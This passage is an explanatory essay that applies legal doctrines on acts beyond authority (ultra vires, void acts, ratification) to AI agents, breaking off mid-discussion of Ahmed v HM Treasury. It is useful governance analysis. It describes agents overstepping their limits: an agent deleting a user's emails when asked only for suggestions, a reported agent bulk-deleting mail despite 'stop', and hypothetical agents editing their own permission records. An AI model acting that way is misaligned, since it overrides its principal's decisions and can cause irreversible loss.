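# Ultra vires and void ab initio as a model for AI agents that act beyond their permissions

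## Acts beyond authority in law, and what an AI agent is permitted to do

Ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers", is the legal term for an act that exceeds the power a law, charter or other grant gave the actor. Courts hold that some such acts never had any legal effect, while others stand until a court sets them aside. AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are programs that read or change outside systems such as a mailbox or a bank account. It can use these tools to do things that its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, never allowed.

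Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give an example. Emily asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has also archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checks at once and finds that she has lost nothing important, since the archived threads were low-priority and the deleted emails were promotions.

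Emily had asked for suggestions, which left the decision with her, but the agent sent the emails before she could make it. The result was fine, and she might well have made the same choices. If she had read the list and answered "yes, go ahead", the same emails would have gone out and she would have had no complaint. The fault was that the agent acted without her permission, and a test for damage alone would not detect it.

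Emily was also lucky. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw almost the same instruction, including "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), her inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to save space, which removed the instruction. The agent then began deleting mail in bulk while she typed "stop" from her phone, and she had to run to her computer to halt it.

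"Undoing" what the agent did to Emily's mailbox could mean several things. She can move the archived threads back. If she uses Gmail, whether she can recover the deleted emails depends on which command the agent used. One command moves a message to the trash. The other deletes it immediately, which "cannot be undone" according to Google's *Method* page. Returning a system to a recorded earlier state is called a rollback. If the agent had sent an email, a rollback of Emily's mailbox would not affect the recipient's copy, and she could only write again to correct it. That would be compensation, a new act that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. A court could also undo the deletion in a purely legal sense, by declaring that it never counted as Emily's act. The declaration would not restore any emails, but it might settle who is responsible for the loss.

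### Four legal terms

Suppose a town council has a statutory power to charge for parking on public roads, and it bills a resident for parking on her own driveway. The bill is ultra vires because the council had no power to charge her. Public.Law's *ultra vires* page lists official definitions that differ on the consequence. The one from New Zealand's Ministry of Justice covers only the overstepping of legal limits, while the one from South Australia's Legal Services Commission adds that the act is "therefore invalid". Much of the argument over the doctrine is about whether an ultra vires act is invalid automatically or only once a court has ruled that it is.

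An act is void ab initio, or void from the beginning, when the law treats it as never having had legal effect. In English law, for example, a marriage between close relatives was never legally valid, according to the UK government's guide *When you can annul a marriage*. The couple need no court decree to make it void, but they may still want one if they have property to divide, such as a house. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Key facts checklists* point out that a decree lets them apply for financial provision.

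A marriage to which one partner did not properly consent is voidable rather than void. It is legally effective unless and until a court annuls it at the request of someone entitled to ask. In English law since 1971, such an annulment has taken effect only from the date of the court's order, so the couple were legally married until then. Other voidable acts, such as a contract that one side obtained by a lie, are cancelled from the start. The difference matters to anyone who relied on the act before it was annulled or cancelled.

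Ratification is later approval that makes an unauthorised act valid, usually from the date of the act. For example, if an office assistant orders a desk without permission, the manager ratifies the order by keeping the desk and paying the invoice after learning the price. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US agency law, defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it (quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*). According to DeMott's *Ratification*, the principal is then in the same position as if the agent had had authority when acting.

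Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, ratification requires a conscious and affirmative decision by a principal who has full knowledge of all the relevant events. By that standard, Emily could ratify the deletions by looking through the trash and deciding to leave it alone. If the agent's report had left the deletions out, she would not ratify them by thanking the agent for a helpful list.

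### Where the doctrine applies

The doctrine is most relevant today to public bodies, whose powers come from statute. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, found 150 decisions containing the phrase "ultra vires" in three years of rulings from the federal trial and appeal courts in the District of Columbia. Of these, 94 date from after January 20, 2025. These figures show how often the argument now comes up in suits against the government, but they do not show how often it succeeds.

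Legislatures can also exceed their powers where a constitution limits them. Canada's constitution divides jurisdiction between the federal Parliament and the provinces. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ultra Vires-Intra Vires* explains that if either passes a law outside its jurisdiction, a court will declare that law ultra vires. A law within the legislature's jurisdiction is intra vires, "within the powers".

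A company's powers used to be limited by its "objects", the purposes its founders wrote down for it. The House of Lords held in Ashbury v Riche in 1875 that a contract outside the objects was void. Founders responded by drafting objects wide enough to cover almost anything, and legislatures later abolished most of the rule for business companies. Vermont Statutes Online's *Ultra vires* is typical of current US state law. It prevents anyone from challenging the validity of a company's act on the ground that the company lacked power, except in a few listed proceedings, such as a shareholder's suit to stop the act.

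An AI agent's permission rarely resembles these grants. Outsiders can look up a statute, a constitution or a registered objects clause before they deal with the body concerned. Emily's grant was a request to her agent, and nobody who received an email from it could have read that request.

### How an AI agent acts

Several steps lie between Emily's request and a missing email. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a common standard for connecting language models to outside software, lays out the sequence. Applied to her mailbox it runs roughly like this:

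1. The client, which is the program Emily is using, asks a server which tools it offers. The model receives that list along with her instruction.
2. The model selects a tool and fills in the details, for example a tool that deletes a message and the number of one message.
3. The client sends this request to the server, with whatever credential the server requires. The request is a tool call.
4. The server carries out the call, and the email leaves the inbox.
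5. The server returns a result, the client passes it to the model, and the model either requests another call or writes its answer to Emily.

The model by itself only produces text, and the outside effect comes at step 4. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, transmit or otherwise act on information. Emily's agent must have made tool calls that she plainly wanted, since it could not suggest deletions without searching her inbox. The calls that archived and deleted mail used the same mechanism. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for the protocol, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

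The tool call that the server receives at step 3 contains the tool's name and its arguments. The protocol also requires metadata about the protocol version and the client program, but no required field holds the principal's instruction. A request to delete message 4821 can therefore look identical whether Emily asked for the deletion or forbade it.

A person could step in before step 4. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny tool calls, and developers may design the interaction differently. Ordinary products now give users the choice. According to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, Anthropic's assistant can write and send emails without approval if the user allows it.

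### Technical access and authority

An agent's technical access is what its credentials and tools let it do, while its authority is what the principal has allowed it to do. An out-of-scope act is one that the agent had the access to perform but not the authority, as with Emily's deletions.

Gmail's permissions show how much the two can differ. A program requests access to a mailbox through one or more "scopes", each of which allows a fixed range of operations. Google's read-only scope allows a program to view messages and settings. The "modify" scope adds writing and sending, but only the widest scope allows permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Read-only access would have been enough for Emily's request, and with it the agent could not have deleted anything. But if she wants to read the suggestions and then have the agent clear out the ones she approves, it needs the modify scope.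 Google has no scope that limits the agent to messages she has approved or makes it wait for her reply. The credential therefore has to cover the whole job, including the part she has not yet permitted.

Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, describes this as a general loss. A credential can record that a system may perform a class of actions but omit the conditions and purposes of the original grant. Like Emily, the report distinguishes between influencing a decision through advice, which exercises no authority, and committing resources or changing the state of something, which does.

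When Emily connected the agent to her mailbox, she accepted a screen listing the access it requested, and someone could argue that she authorised deletion by doing so. Her click is good evidence that she was willing for the program to be able to delete mail, and it may well protect Google, which acted on a valid credential, but it is weak evidence of what she wanted done on this occasion. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) asks whether the agent reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wishes it to act so, given what the principal has communicated. Emily's request for suggestions is better evidence of her wishes because she made it after the click and for this task.

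Writers on agent security mostly distinguish what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark recorded out-of-scope acts in 19.2% of its runs, observe that being able to delete the files in a workspace is not permission to delete them. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent may hold a valid token but lack the delegated authority for a particular request. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, extend the distinction to legal authority. They say that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

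*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates capability from authority as firmly as Zhang and colleagues do, but it denies that instructions to an agent establish enforceable boundaries by themselves. Zhang and colleagues hold that the boundary comes from the instruction. Both can be right, because a limit can exist with nothing to enforce it. Emily's instructions set what her agent was allowed to do, but the modify scope, had she granted it, would have made the agent able to do more.

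### Two questions and four views

The doctrine must answer two questions to be useful here. The first is which acts fall outside the grant. Emily's case is easy because she said "suggest". If she had said "clean up my inbox", deleting promotions would probably be inside the grant, and unsubscribing her from a mailing list might or might not be. Human agents get vague instructions too, and agency law handles them with implied authority, which *AI Agents and the Law (2025)* describes as authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to need.

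The other question is what happens to the effects of an act once it is found to be beyond authority. The emails may be in the trash or permanently deleted, and a colleague may already have acted on a reply. Blycha and colleagues ask what the legal position is when an agent exceeds its authority, and complain that answers come slowly and after the fact, if at all. Nobody seems to have worked out the full ultra vires scheme for AI agents, so it can only be applied to them by analogy.

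There are four views on how to deal with acts beyond an agent's authority. The strictest is that such an act never has legal effect, so the law should treat Emily's deletions as void from the start. A second view is that the act is valid until someone entitled to challenge it has it set aside, which protects people who relied on it in the meantime. A third is to use agency law instead of ultra vires, since its rules on authority and ratification already deal with unauthorised acts. However, *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot legally be agents at common law. The fourth, which many engineers prefer, is to check every tool call before it runs and block those outside the agent's permissions, so that no act has to be annulled afterwards.

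## The view that an act beyond power never had legal effect

On the strictest view, nothing Emily did after the deletions could make them legally her act. That is a severe result when the deletions involved only a few promotional emails. Courts developed the rule for companies and public bodies whose limits came from a legislature or a constitution, and the case for it is strongest for those bodies.

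### A delegate cannot enlarge its own power

The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company registered under the Companies Act 1862. Its memorandum, or founding document, stated its objects, beginning with making, selling or hiring out railway carriages. The company then agreed to finance a railway that Riche and his brother were to build in Belgium, from Antwerp to Tournai. When it backed out, Riche sued, and the company pleaded that it had never had the power to make the contract.

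When the House of Lords held the contract void in 1875, Lord Cairns added that the shareholders could not have ratified it even unanimously. Only someone who could have authorised an act beforehand can ratify it, and the shareholders could not have authorised this contract because Parliament confined a company to its registered objects. The limit also protected people who had no vote, such as a lender who had advanced money to a carriage maker and did not want to fund a Belgian railway.

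The judges in the court below had split evenly. Mr Justice Blackburn thought that a corporation could make any contract unless the legislature took that power away, and he saw no sign that the 1862 Act had. He read the memorandum as restricting what the managers could do on the company's behalf while leaving the company itself able to contract. The strict rule therefore depends on treating the memorandum as a limit on what the company can do, not merely on what its managers should do. Modern company statutes largely follow Blackburn's position.

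American courts reasoned the same way. In 1879 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Railroad Company* that a chartered corporation has only the powers its statute confers. Listing some powers excluded all others, and a company could not gain more by acting as if it had them.

The strict rule is appealing for AI agents because an agent could not add to its own authority. A language model can produce a plausible argument that its principal would have wanted almost anything, and an agent with wide access may be able to edit the file that records its permissions, but under the rule neither would give it more authority. Emily's agent could not acquire the power to delete mail by reasoning that promotional emails are worthless, or by pointing out that it had deleted some last week.

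The bar on ratification applies less well to AI agents. Ashbury's shareholders could not lift a limit that Parliament had set. Emily set her agent's limit herself and could have allowed the deletions from the start, so Lord Cairns's reasoning gives no reason to stop her from approving them later. It would if a higher authority had set the limit. For example, if a court had ordered Emily's employer to preserve all its email during a lawsuit against the company, she could not have authorised her agent to delete work messages, so she could not ratify the deletions either.

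### Payment and delay cure nothing

In 1867 the Tennessee legislature gave a board of five commissioners the powers of the elected justices of the peace who governed Shelby County. The justices went to court within a month of the statute's passage and lost. The board subscribed $300,000 to the stock of the Mississippi River Railroad Company and, while the justices' appeal was pending, issued 300 county bonds of $1,000 each to pay for it. In 1871 Tennessee's highest court held that the state constitution did not allow the legislature to replace the justices in this way, so the board had never lawfully existed.

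A holder of 29 of the bonds sued the county for payment, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Norton v. Shelby County* in 1886. The county had acted as if it owed the money. After the county justices regained control, they collected the tax that the board had ordered for the bonds, paid interest and redeemed bonds as they fell due. The county also kept the railroad stock and exercised its rights as a shareholder. The bondholder still lost. Justice Field wrote that an unconstitutional statute "confers no rights; it imposes no duties; it affords no protection". It also creates no office, so the commissioners had never held one.

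The bondholder's lawyers had relied on a doctrine that generally upholds the acts of officials whose appointment or election was faulty. It protects members of the public, who cannot investigate every official's right to office. Field accepted the doctrine but confined it to offices that lawfully exist. The claim that the county had ratified the bonds also failed, because only a minority of the county's justices had acted before May 1870, when a new state constitution began to require the prior assent of three-quarters of the voters.

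Field's distinction could apply to AI agents. Suppose a company has created a purchasing role for an agent, and a manager assigns an agent to it without the security review that company policy requires. A supplier who fills the agent's orders resembles a citizen who dealt with a badly appointed official, and has a fair claim to be paid. If the company never created the role and an agent with access to the ordering system began to place orders, the supplier would have no contract to enforce under the reasoning in Norton.

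A practical reason not to treat delay as consent is that a principal cannot read thousands of tool calls, so silence about any one of them is weak evidence of approval. If silence counted as approval, an agent's authority would grow with each act that nobody noticed.

But Norton fits that argument poorly, because Shelby County knew about the bonds and taxed its residents to pay for them. A rule that makes sense for an inattentive principal protected an attentive one here, at the expense of a bondholder whose bond carried the county court's seal and cited the statutes under which the board had issued it.

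### Nobody has to prove harm

The Central Transportation Company ran railway sleeping cars in the eastern United States. In 1870 it leased its entire business to Pullman's Palace Car Company for 99 years, at $264,000 a year, and promised to stay out of the trade. The arrangement ran without much trouble for about fifteen years, and Pullman paid $3,960,000 in that time. Then the companies fell out and Pullman refused to pay the agreed rent. Central sued for $198,000, three quarters of a year's rent. Pullman replied that Central's charter had never given it the power to lease out its entire business.

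In *Central Transportation Co. v. Pullman's Palace Car Co.* (1891), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Central's lease to Pullman was void because it exceeded Central's corporate powers and abandoned its duty to the public. Central could not recover the rent even for a period in which Pullman had used the cars.

The ruling did not depend on proof that the lease had injured anyone, and the company that raised the objection had been using the leased property. When the dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1898, in *Pullman's Palace Car Company v. Central Transportation Company*, Justice Peckham quoted Lord Mansfield's 1775 remark that such an objection "sounds at all times very ill in the mouth of the defendant". Courts allow it for reasons of public policy, and the defendant benefits by accident. Peckham acknowledged that some state courts, including New York's, would have let the owner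 collect rent for the time the tenant had possession.

A rule that requires no proof of harm has an advantage for AI agents, because the harm may be hard to find or measure. An agent that opens a salary file it had no reason to read may leave no trace except a line in a log. Under such a rule, a court or auditor needs to decide only whether the act was within the agent's permissions, without tracing its consequences.

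The drawback is that a void contract is void for both sides. An agent might exceed its instructions by signing a three-year contract for paper at a low price. If prices then rise, the supplier may look for a way out and discover that the agent had no authority to sign for more than a year. If the contract never had legal effect, the supplier can abandon it, as Pullman did, and the principal loses a bargain that it would gladly have approved. Allowing only the principal to invoke the lack of authority would avoid this, but it would make the contract voidable rather than void.

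The 1898 suit was about what Central could get back. The court would not enforce the lease, but it held that Pullman had impliedly promised to return the property or pay for it. The cars had merged into Pullman's fleet, so Pullman had to pay. The lower court had awarded $4,235,044, starting from the market price of Central's shares in 1870. Peckham rejected that measure because a share price includes hopes about future earnings and the skill of the management, and Pullman had received neither as property. Central's railroad contracts and patents had expired, and the court allowed nothing for them or for the break-up of the business. That left the cars and their equipment, which the court valued at $710,846.50, and $17,000 in cash.

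The court also declined to reopen the fifteen years in which both companies had kept to the lease, so the rent already paid was not returned. Although the court called the lease "utterly void", it left most of what had happened under it undisturbed, and Central lost the ability to sue on its terms. Repayment under void contracts has its complications, but the basic result would suit many agent cases. If an agent bought printer paper without authority, the company would not owe the contract price, but it would have to return the paper or pay what it was worth.

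### Whether people can agree that an act will be void

A legislature or a constitution had set the limit in each of these cases. The limits on an AI agent usually come from a private person or a company, so it matters whether private parties can make acts beyond the limits they set void from the start. Delaware's courts have considered that question in disputes over limited liability companies, or LLCs. The owners of an LLC, called its members, run it under a contract among themselves.

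The first of these disputes was CompoSecure v. CardUX, in 2018. A maker of metal payment cards tried to escape a sales agreement that obliged it to pay commission, arguing that its board and investors had never given the approval its LLC agreement required. The LLC agreement described certain kinds of unapproved acts as "void and of no force or effect whatsoever". The Delaware Supreme Court held that a missing approval would ordinarily make a contract voidable, which leaves room for defences such as ratification. If this clause applied, however, its wording overrode the ordinary rule, and the contract was void with no such defence available. The trial court later found that the clause did not cover the sales agreement, so the company remained bound by it.

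Five years later, the consequences were harsher in *Holifield v. XRI Investment Holdings LLC* (Justice Valihura, 2023). Gregory Holifield had co-founded XRI, a company that recycles water for the oil and gas industry, and kept a minority stake after funds affiliated with Morgan Stanley bought control in 2016. The LLC agreement barred members from transferring their units, with a few exceptions. One allowed a transfer to an entity that the member wholly owned, if the member received nothing in exchange. Under the agreement, any transfer outside the exceptions "shall be void", and XRI was not to record it or treat the recipient as the owner.

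In June 2018 Holifield moved his units into Blue, a company he owned. He told XRI the transfer was for estate planning, but he needed it to secure a $3.5 million loan from an outside fund to another of his businesses. The trial judge held that the loan counted as something received in exchange, so the transfer broke the agreement.

XRI's chief executive had helped Holifield to work out the loan and had countersigned one of the transfer documents. XRI's lawyers obtained the full loan papers in April 2019 and soon formed "a strong opinion" that the loan violated the agreement. They wrote to Holifield to reserve XRI's rights, but XRI then did nothing for eighteen months. One of its directors from Morgan Stanley testified that pursuing the matter "wasn't worth the hassle and legal expense".

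Challenging the transfer became worthwhile for XRI when Holifield defaulted on a separate debt. XRI had lent $10.6 million to one of his businesses, with his units as security. In October 2020 it sent him a proposal to take the units in full settlement. The proposal would bind him if he didn't respond within twenty days. XRI sent it by courier to a building that its chief executive knew Holifield had sold, and Holifield never received it. When he objected in December that Blue owned the units and had received no proposal, XRI asserted for the first time that the transfer to Blue was invalid and that Holifield had therefore owned the units all along.

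The trial judge accepted Holifield's evidence that the units were worth $40 million to $50 million more than the roughly $12.3 million he owed. The court did not have to decide whether XRI's seizure of the units was lawful, but only if the transfer was void could XRI argue that it had written to the right owner.

The trial judge found that XRI had acquiesced, meaning that it had knowingly gone along with the transfer and led Holifield to believe in good faith that it was valid. That would normally have defeated XRI's claim. He ruled for XRI only because CompoSecure bound him, called the outcome inequitable, and invited the Supreme Court to change the rule. He proposed that only acts that break limits set by the state should be incurably void, and that a breach of a private limit should be voidable, whatever the contract called it. He reasoned that private parties cannot agree to impose criminal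 penalties on each other, and that they likewise should not be able to take away a court's power to do justice by writing the word "void" in a contract.

The Supreme Court refused. Valihura relied chiefly on the Delaware statute for LLCs, which aims to give "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". She reasoned that the members had chosen this consequence in clear language, and that a court that ignored it would be rewriting their bargain. They didn't need a special formula, although the word "void" by itself could be ambiguous in another contract. She acknowledged that voidness has severe consequences and that one void act can make later acts void too. The result troubled her less than it did the trial judge, because Holifield had concealed details of the loan and misdescribed his purpose, and in her view XRI could reasonably wait for a default before it acted.

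Members have a sensible reason to want so strict a rule. *For Delaware LLCs, Contractual Freedom Overrides Equitable Defenses* (2023), by Sidley, the law firm that represented XRI, calls it the "pick your partner" principle. Owners of a closely held business do not want one member's creditor to become their partner. The firm advises drafters to bar the company from recording a forbidden transfer, since such provisions make the intention plainer than any choice of adjective. Keeping the transfer out of the register also makes it less likely to mislead anyone.

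Still, XRI's conduct exposes a serious weakness in a rule that ignores acquiescence. XRI could leave the transfer alone while it made no difference, then disown it once it could profit by doing so. A firm could likewise watch its AI agent trade outside its mandate for a year, keep the profits, and declare the trades void after the first large loss. The other side could argue that the profitable trades were void too, as Pullman did with the lease, but only if it learned what the mandate was.

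The court's reasoning in Holifield also depends on consent, which is usually missing when an AI agent acts. Holifield himself had signed the agreement that made the transfer void, whereas a supplier who receives an order from an agent has normally signed nothing about the agent's limits. A company could try to fix this by agreeing with its suppliers that any order above $5,000 is void unless a named employee confirms it. A Delaware court might not enforce that clause as strictly as it enforced XRI's, because Valihura repeatedly distinguished LLC agreements from other contracts. For limits that a principal has told nobody about, the trial judge's proposal is the better guide.

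Delaware's legislature has since moved toward his view. A 2021 amendment allowed LLCs to ratify their own void acts, but the court held that this did not cover a transfer by a member, such as Holifield's. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, in force since August 1, 2025, extends ratification to acts by members, managers and other persons. The people whose approval a void act originally needed can ratify it expressly or by implication, including through "inaction, or acquiescence", and it then counts as valid from the time it was done. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Proposed Amendments to Delaware's LLC and Partnership Acts* (2025), the drafters intended a different rule from the one in Holifield.

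The amendment covers only acts that the LLC statute or the LLC agreement would allow if someone had approved them properly. Roughly, owners can now cure a breach of their own limits, even by silence, but they cannot approve what the state forbids. This is close to the line the trial judge wanted to draw. This rule would also give the right answers for Emily, who could forgive the deletion of her promotions but not the destruction of messages that a court had ordered her employer to keep.

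### Whether annulment is a penalty

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in chapter 3 of *The Concept of Law* (1961) that annulment is not a kind of punishment. Someone who assumes that it is might object that annulment is pointless for an AI agent, because the agent owns no property and is no worse off if a court declares that its purchase order never bound anyone.

Hart was attacking the theory, associated with the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, that laws are orders backed by threats. The theory fits the criminal law fairly well, but it is harder to apply to rules that enable people to do things, such as the rule that a will needs two witnesses, because nobody is ordered to make a will. A defender of the theory can answer that the threat is that a will without witnesses will be void.

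One of Hart's two replies is that nullity often does no harm to the person who broke the rule. A judge may not care whether an order made without jurisdiction stands. Someone sued on a contract they made while under age may be glad that it is not binding.

Hart's other, deeper reply is that nullity is part of the rule itself. The rule against theft would still make sense without a punishment, but there would be no rule requiring witnesses to a will if a will were equally good without them. Hart compared this to scoring in a game. If a team scored whether or not the ball went between the posts, there would be no scoring rule. A missed shot doesn't count because of what the rule means, not as a punishment for missing.

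If Hart is right, the agent's indifference is no reason against annulling its acts. Annulment settles whether a purchase order binds the company, which doesn't depend on whether the agent cares. The same is true when a human clerk signs a contract without authority and has no personal stake in it.

But his argument also shows that annulment can't be expected to do much to change an agent's behaviour. The threat of nullity gives people a reason to find two witnesses only if they want a valid will. An agent trying to buy something may need the seller to treat the order as binding, and a seller who knows that unauthorised orders are void will ask for confirmation and may stop the purchase. An agent trying to empty an inbox doesn't need anyone to recognise its act as valid, so nobody is in the seller's position to stop it.

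Emily's instruction to suggest deletions but not make them would still be intelligible if it had no legal consequences. In that respect, by Hart's test, it is more like the rule against theft than the rule about wills. Her agent would have disobeyed her even if the law had no concept of void acts.

Strict nullity therefore fits some of an agent's acts much better than others. A contract, a vote or a transfer of shares has its effect because people and institutions recognise it, so a court can remove that effect by declaring that the act never counted. Such a declaration would not restore a file that an agent had deleted.

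## The view that an act beyond power stands until it is set aside

If an AI agent orders goods without authority, a supplier who has already shipped them has no contract under the strict view. Under the rival view, the order is binding until someone with the power to cancel it does so. Courts and legislatures have moved a long way towards the rival view since Ashbury and Norton, mainly because people act on official decisions and company contracts long before a court rules on them.

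### Someone has to rule that an act is void

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution and sat on the constitutional court it created, denied in *Judicial Review of Legislation* (1942) that a legal system could contain acts that were void ab initio. He argued that calling an act null means little unless it is settled who may establish that it is null. To avoid anarchy, legal systems give that power to certain authorities, usually courts. The act must exist in law until one of them rules, because otherwise the court would have nothing to rule on. The ruling therefore changes the act's legal status. A court may cancel the act from the day it was made, which looks just like nullity from the beginning, but Kelsen considered this retroactive annulment.

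Anyone who ignores a statute because they think it unconstitutional therefore takes the risk that a court will disagree. Kelsen's example was the US Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which the companies it covered ignored from the day it came into force. On November 21, 1935, the Attorney General told prosecutors not to enforce the Act's criminal provisions until the courts had settled whether it was valid. Kelsen found this period of doubt unsatisfactory because nobody could say precisely what legal effect the Act had while the lawsuits ran.

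Austria had tried to avoid such doubt by giving one court the power to annul statutes. Before 1920 its courts had only narrow powers of review. Kelsen feared that if every court could review statutes, they would contradict one another, because even the highest ordinary court did not bind the lower ones. Under the new constitution, an annulment normally applied only to the future, except in the case that had brought the statute before the court, so a successful challenger usually benefited. The court could also delay an annulment for up to a year to give parliament time to pass a replacement.

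A company that runs many agents could have the same trouble with contradictory decisions. If every employee can decide that an agent's order is void, the warehouse might accept a delivery that the accounts department refuses to pay for. Giving one named person the power to cancel orders would prevent this.

Kelsen's argument has a gap, though. Somebody must make the final decision on whether an act was within the actor's power, but it does not follow that the act was valid until then. Only certain people may certify a death, but the patient was dead before anyone signed the certificate. *The Standard Theory of Administrative Unlawfulness* reaches a position similar to Kelsen's by a different argument. It holds that unlawfulness does not make an official act invalid but places the court under a duty to invalidate it. Others still hold the strict view that unlawful official acts are void from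 the start, and Public Law for Everyone's *In Defence of Classical Administrative Law* (2025) introduces a new paper that argues for it.

### People who relied on the act

The Chicot County Drainage District in Arkansas issued bonds in 1924 and stopped paying on them in 1932. In 1934 Congress passed a law that let local public bodies reduce their debts through the federal courts. The district used it, and in March 1936 a court approved a plan that the holders of more than two-thirds of the debt had accepted. The court's decree cancelled the old bonds and set up a fund for holders who had not yet exchanged theirs. About two months later, the U.S. Supreme Court held the law unconstitutional in a different case.

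Baxter State Bank and others then sued for payment on fourteen of the old bonds, each for $1,000. They relied on Norton to argue that the law could not support the decree. In *Chicot County Drainage Dist. v. Baxter State Bank* (Hughes, 1940), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that a statute's existence before a court strikes it down is "an operative fact", and that "the past cannot always be erased by a new judicial declaration". The bondholders had known about the debt proceedings and could have challenged the law then.

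That last point limits the ruling, because Hughes was protecting a final court decree made after notice to the people it affected, and an agent's purchase order has been through no comparable process. Respecting reliance also doesn't always help the more sympathetic side. In Chicot, giving effect to a decree made under an unconstitutional statute let a drainage district escape its bonds, just as treating such a statute as nothing had let a county escape its bonds in Norton.

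The de facto officer doctrine, which the bondholder in Norton invoked without success, protects reliance on a person acting as an officer. If a registrar has married couples for years and the official who appointed her turns out to have had no power to do so, a court can remove her but will generally uphold the marriages. The U.S. Supreme Court did something similar for a whole agency in Buckley v. Valeo in 1976. It held that only officers appointed as the Constitution requires could exercise most of the Federal Election Commission's powers, and that the commission's members had not been appointed that way. But it accepted the commission's past acts as valid, and suspended its ruling on those powers for up to 30 days so that Congress could reconstitute the commission.

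The doctrine protects an act less when someone objects in time. In Ryder v. United States (1995), a member of the Coast Guard had told the military appeal court hearing his case that two of its judges were not properly appointed. The Supreme Court gave him a new hearing. Upholding the judges' decision anyway would have left people little reason to raise such objections.

### The theory of the second actor

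On November 5, 1994, Peter Boddington was smoking on a train to Brighton and refused to put out his cigarette. The operator had banned smoking on all its trains nearly two years earlier, and a magistrate fined him £10. He argued that Parliament had given the railway a power of "regulating" travel, including smoking, and that a total ban went beyond regulation. The no-smoking notices were therefore ultra vires, he said, and he had committed no offence. The court that first heard his appeal held that he could not raise this as a defence to a criminal charge.

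The House of Lords disagreed in *Boddington v. British Transport Police* (Irvine, Browne-Wilkinson and colleagues, 1998). It let Boddington raise the defence, but he still lost because the judges thought that banning smoking was one way to regulate the use of a railway. Lord Irvine thought that convicting someone for breaking an unlawful rule was contrary to the rule of law. He held that a court presumes an official act to be lawful, but once it finds otherwise, it recognises the act "as never having had any legal effect at all".

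Boddington's case is awkward for Kelsen's view. Magistrates have no power to quash a railway's decisions, so if an unlawful ban were valid until a competent court annulled it, a magistrate would have to convict a smoker under a rule that a higher court might strike down the next day.

But Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who agreed that Boddington could raise the defence, doubted that an unlawful act had no legal consequences before a court ruled on it. By then people would have arranged their lives around the act, and the ruling "cannot rewrite history". Lord Slynn added that reversing what people had done could cause more serious difficulties than the invalidity.

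The Cambridge lawyer Christopher Forsyth had proposed a way to satisfy both concerns, and one of the other judges, Lord Steyn, approved it in Boddington. *The legal effect of unlawful administrative acts* (2001) starts from the fact that English courts call unlawful acts void but often treat them as effective until someone challenges them. Forsyth argues that an unlawful act is void in law, with no temporary validity, but that it exists in fact and other people act on it. Whether what they do is valid depends on their own legal powers. A court should ask whether the second actor's power requires the first act to be valid or only to have taken place.

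Whether a defendant can rely on the unlawfulness of an official order can depend on what the offence requires. A planning authority had ordered Wicks to remove part of a building, and he was prosecuted for ignoring the notice. He argued that the authority had issued it in bad faith. The House of Lords upheld his conviction because the offence required only a notice that was valid in form. In DPP v Head, a man was charged with having sex with a woman detained in an institution for "defectives", as the law then called them. His conviction was quashed because the offence required that she be lawfully detained, and the order that sent her there was unlawful.

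Statutes sometimes settle the matter expressly. Under the UK's Marriage Act 1949, a wedding in a registered building is valid even if nobody had properly certified it as a place of worship. But a couple who knowingly marry on an expired certificate are not validly married.

Forsyth preferred his theory to a general presumption that official acts are valid until a court sets them aside. Such a presumption would imply that Parliament had given officials a power to make unlawful decisions, and people who could not afford to sue would have to obey them. He admitted that his guidance on hard cases was less concrete than he would have liked. Lord Irvine supplied one principle, that a court should be readier to let the second act stand if the first was aimed at a particular person who had a fair chance to challenge it. Wicks had already appealed against his notice, whereas a passenger might learn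 of a smoking ban only on boarding the train.

The theory would work well for AI agents, because one agent's output is often what the next person or program starts from. Suppose an agent without authority marks a shipment as approved, and a warehouse manager releases the goods. If company procedure lets the manager release anything the system shows as approved, the manager acted properly, just as the court that convicted Wicks acted properly. If the procedure requires approval by an authorised buyer, the release was improper too. The company can choose between these rules in advance, so it does not have to decide after each incident whether the agent's approval was void.

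An agent should not be able to use the theory to authorise itself. Forsyth discusses a prison governor who calculated a prisoner's release date in good faith, on the law as it then stood, and held her until that date. The courts later corrected the law, which meant she had been held 59 days too long. The governor had both made the calculation and acted on it, and the prisoner recovered damages. An agent that writes an approval into a file and then relies on it has a much weaker excuse than the governor.

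### Suspending a ruling

In 2010, the UK Supreme Court considered in Ahmed v HM Treasury (No 2) whether a court that has found an act unlawful can give people time to adjust. The Treasury had frozen the assets of suspected terrorists under orders that Parliament had never debated. On January 27 the court held that one of the orders and part of another were ultra vires. The Treasury asked it to delay quashing them until Parliament could legislate, because banks might otherwise release the money.

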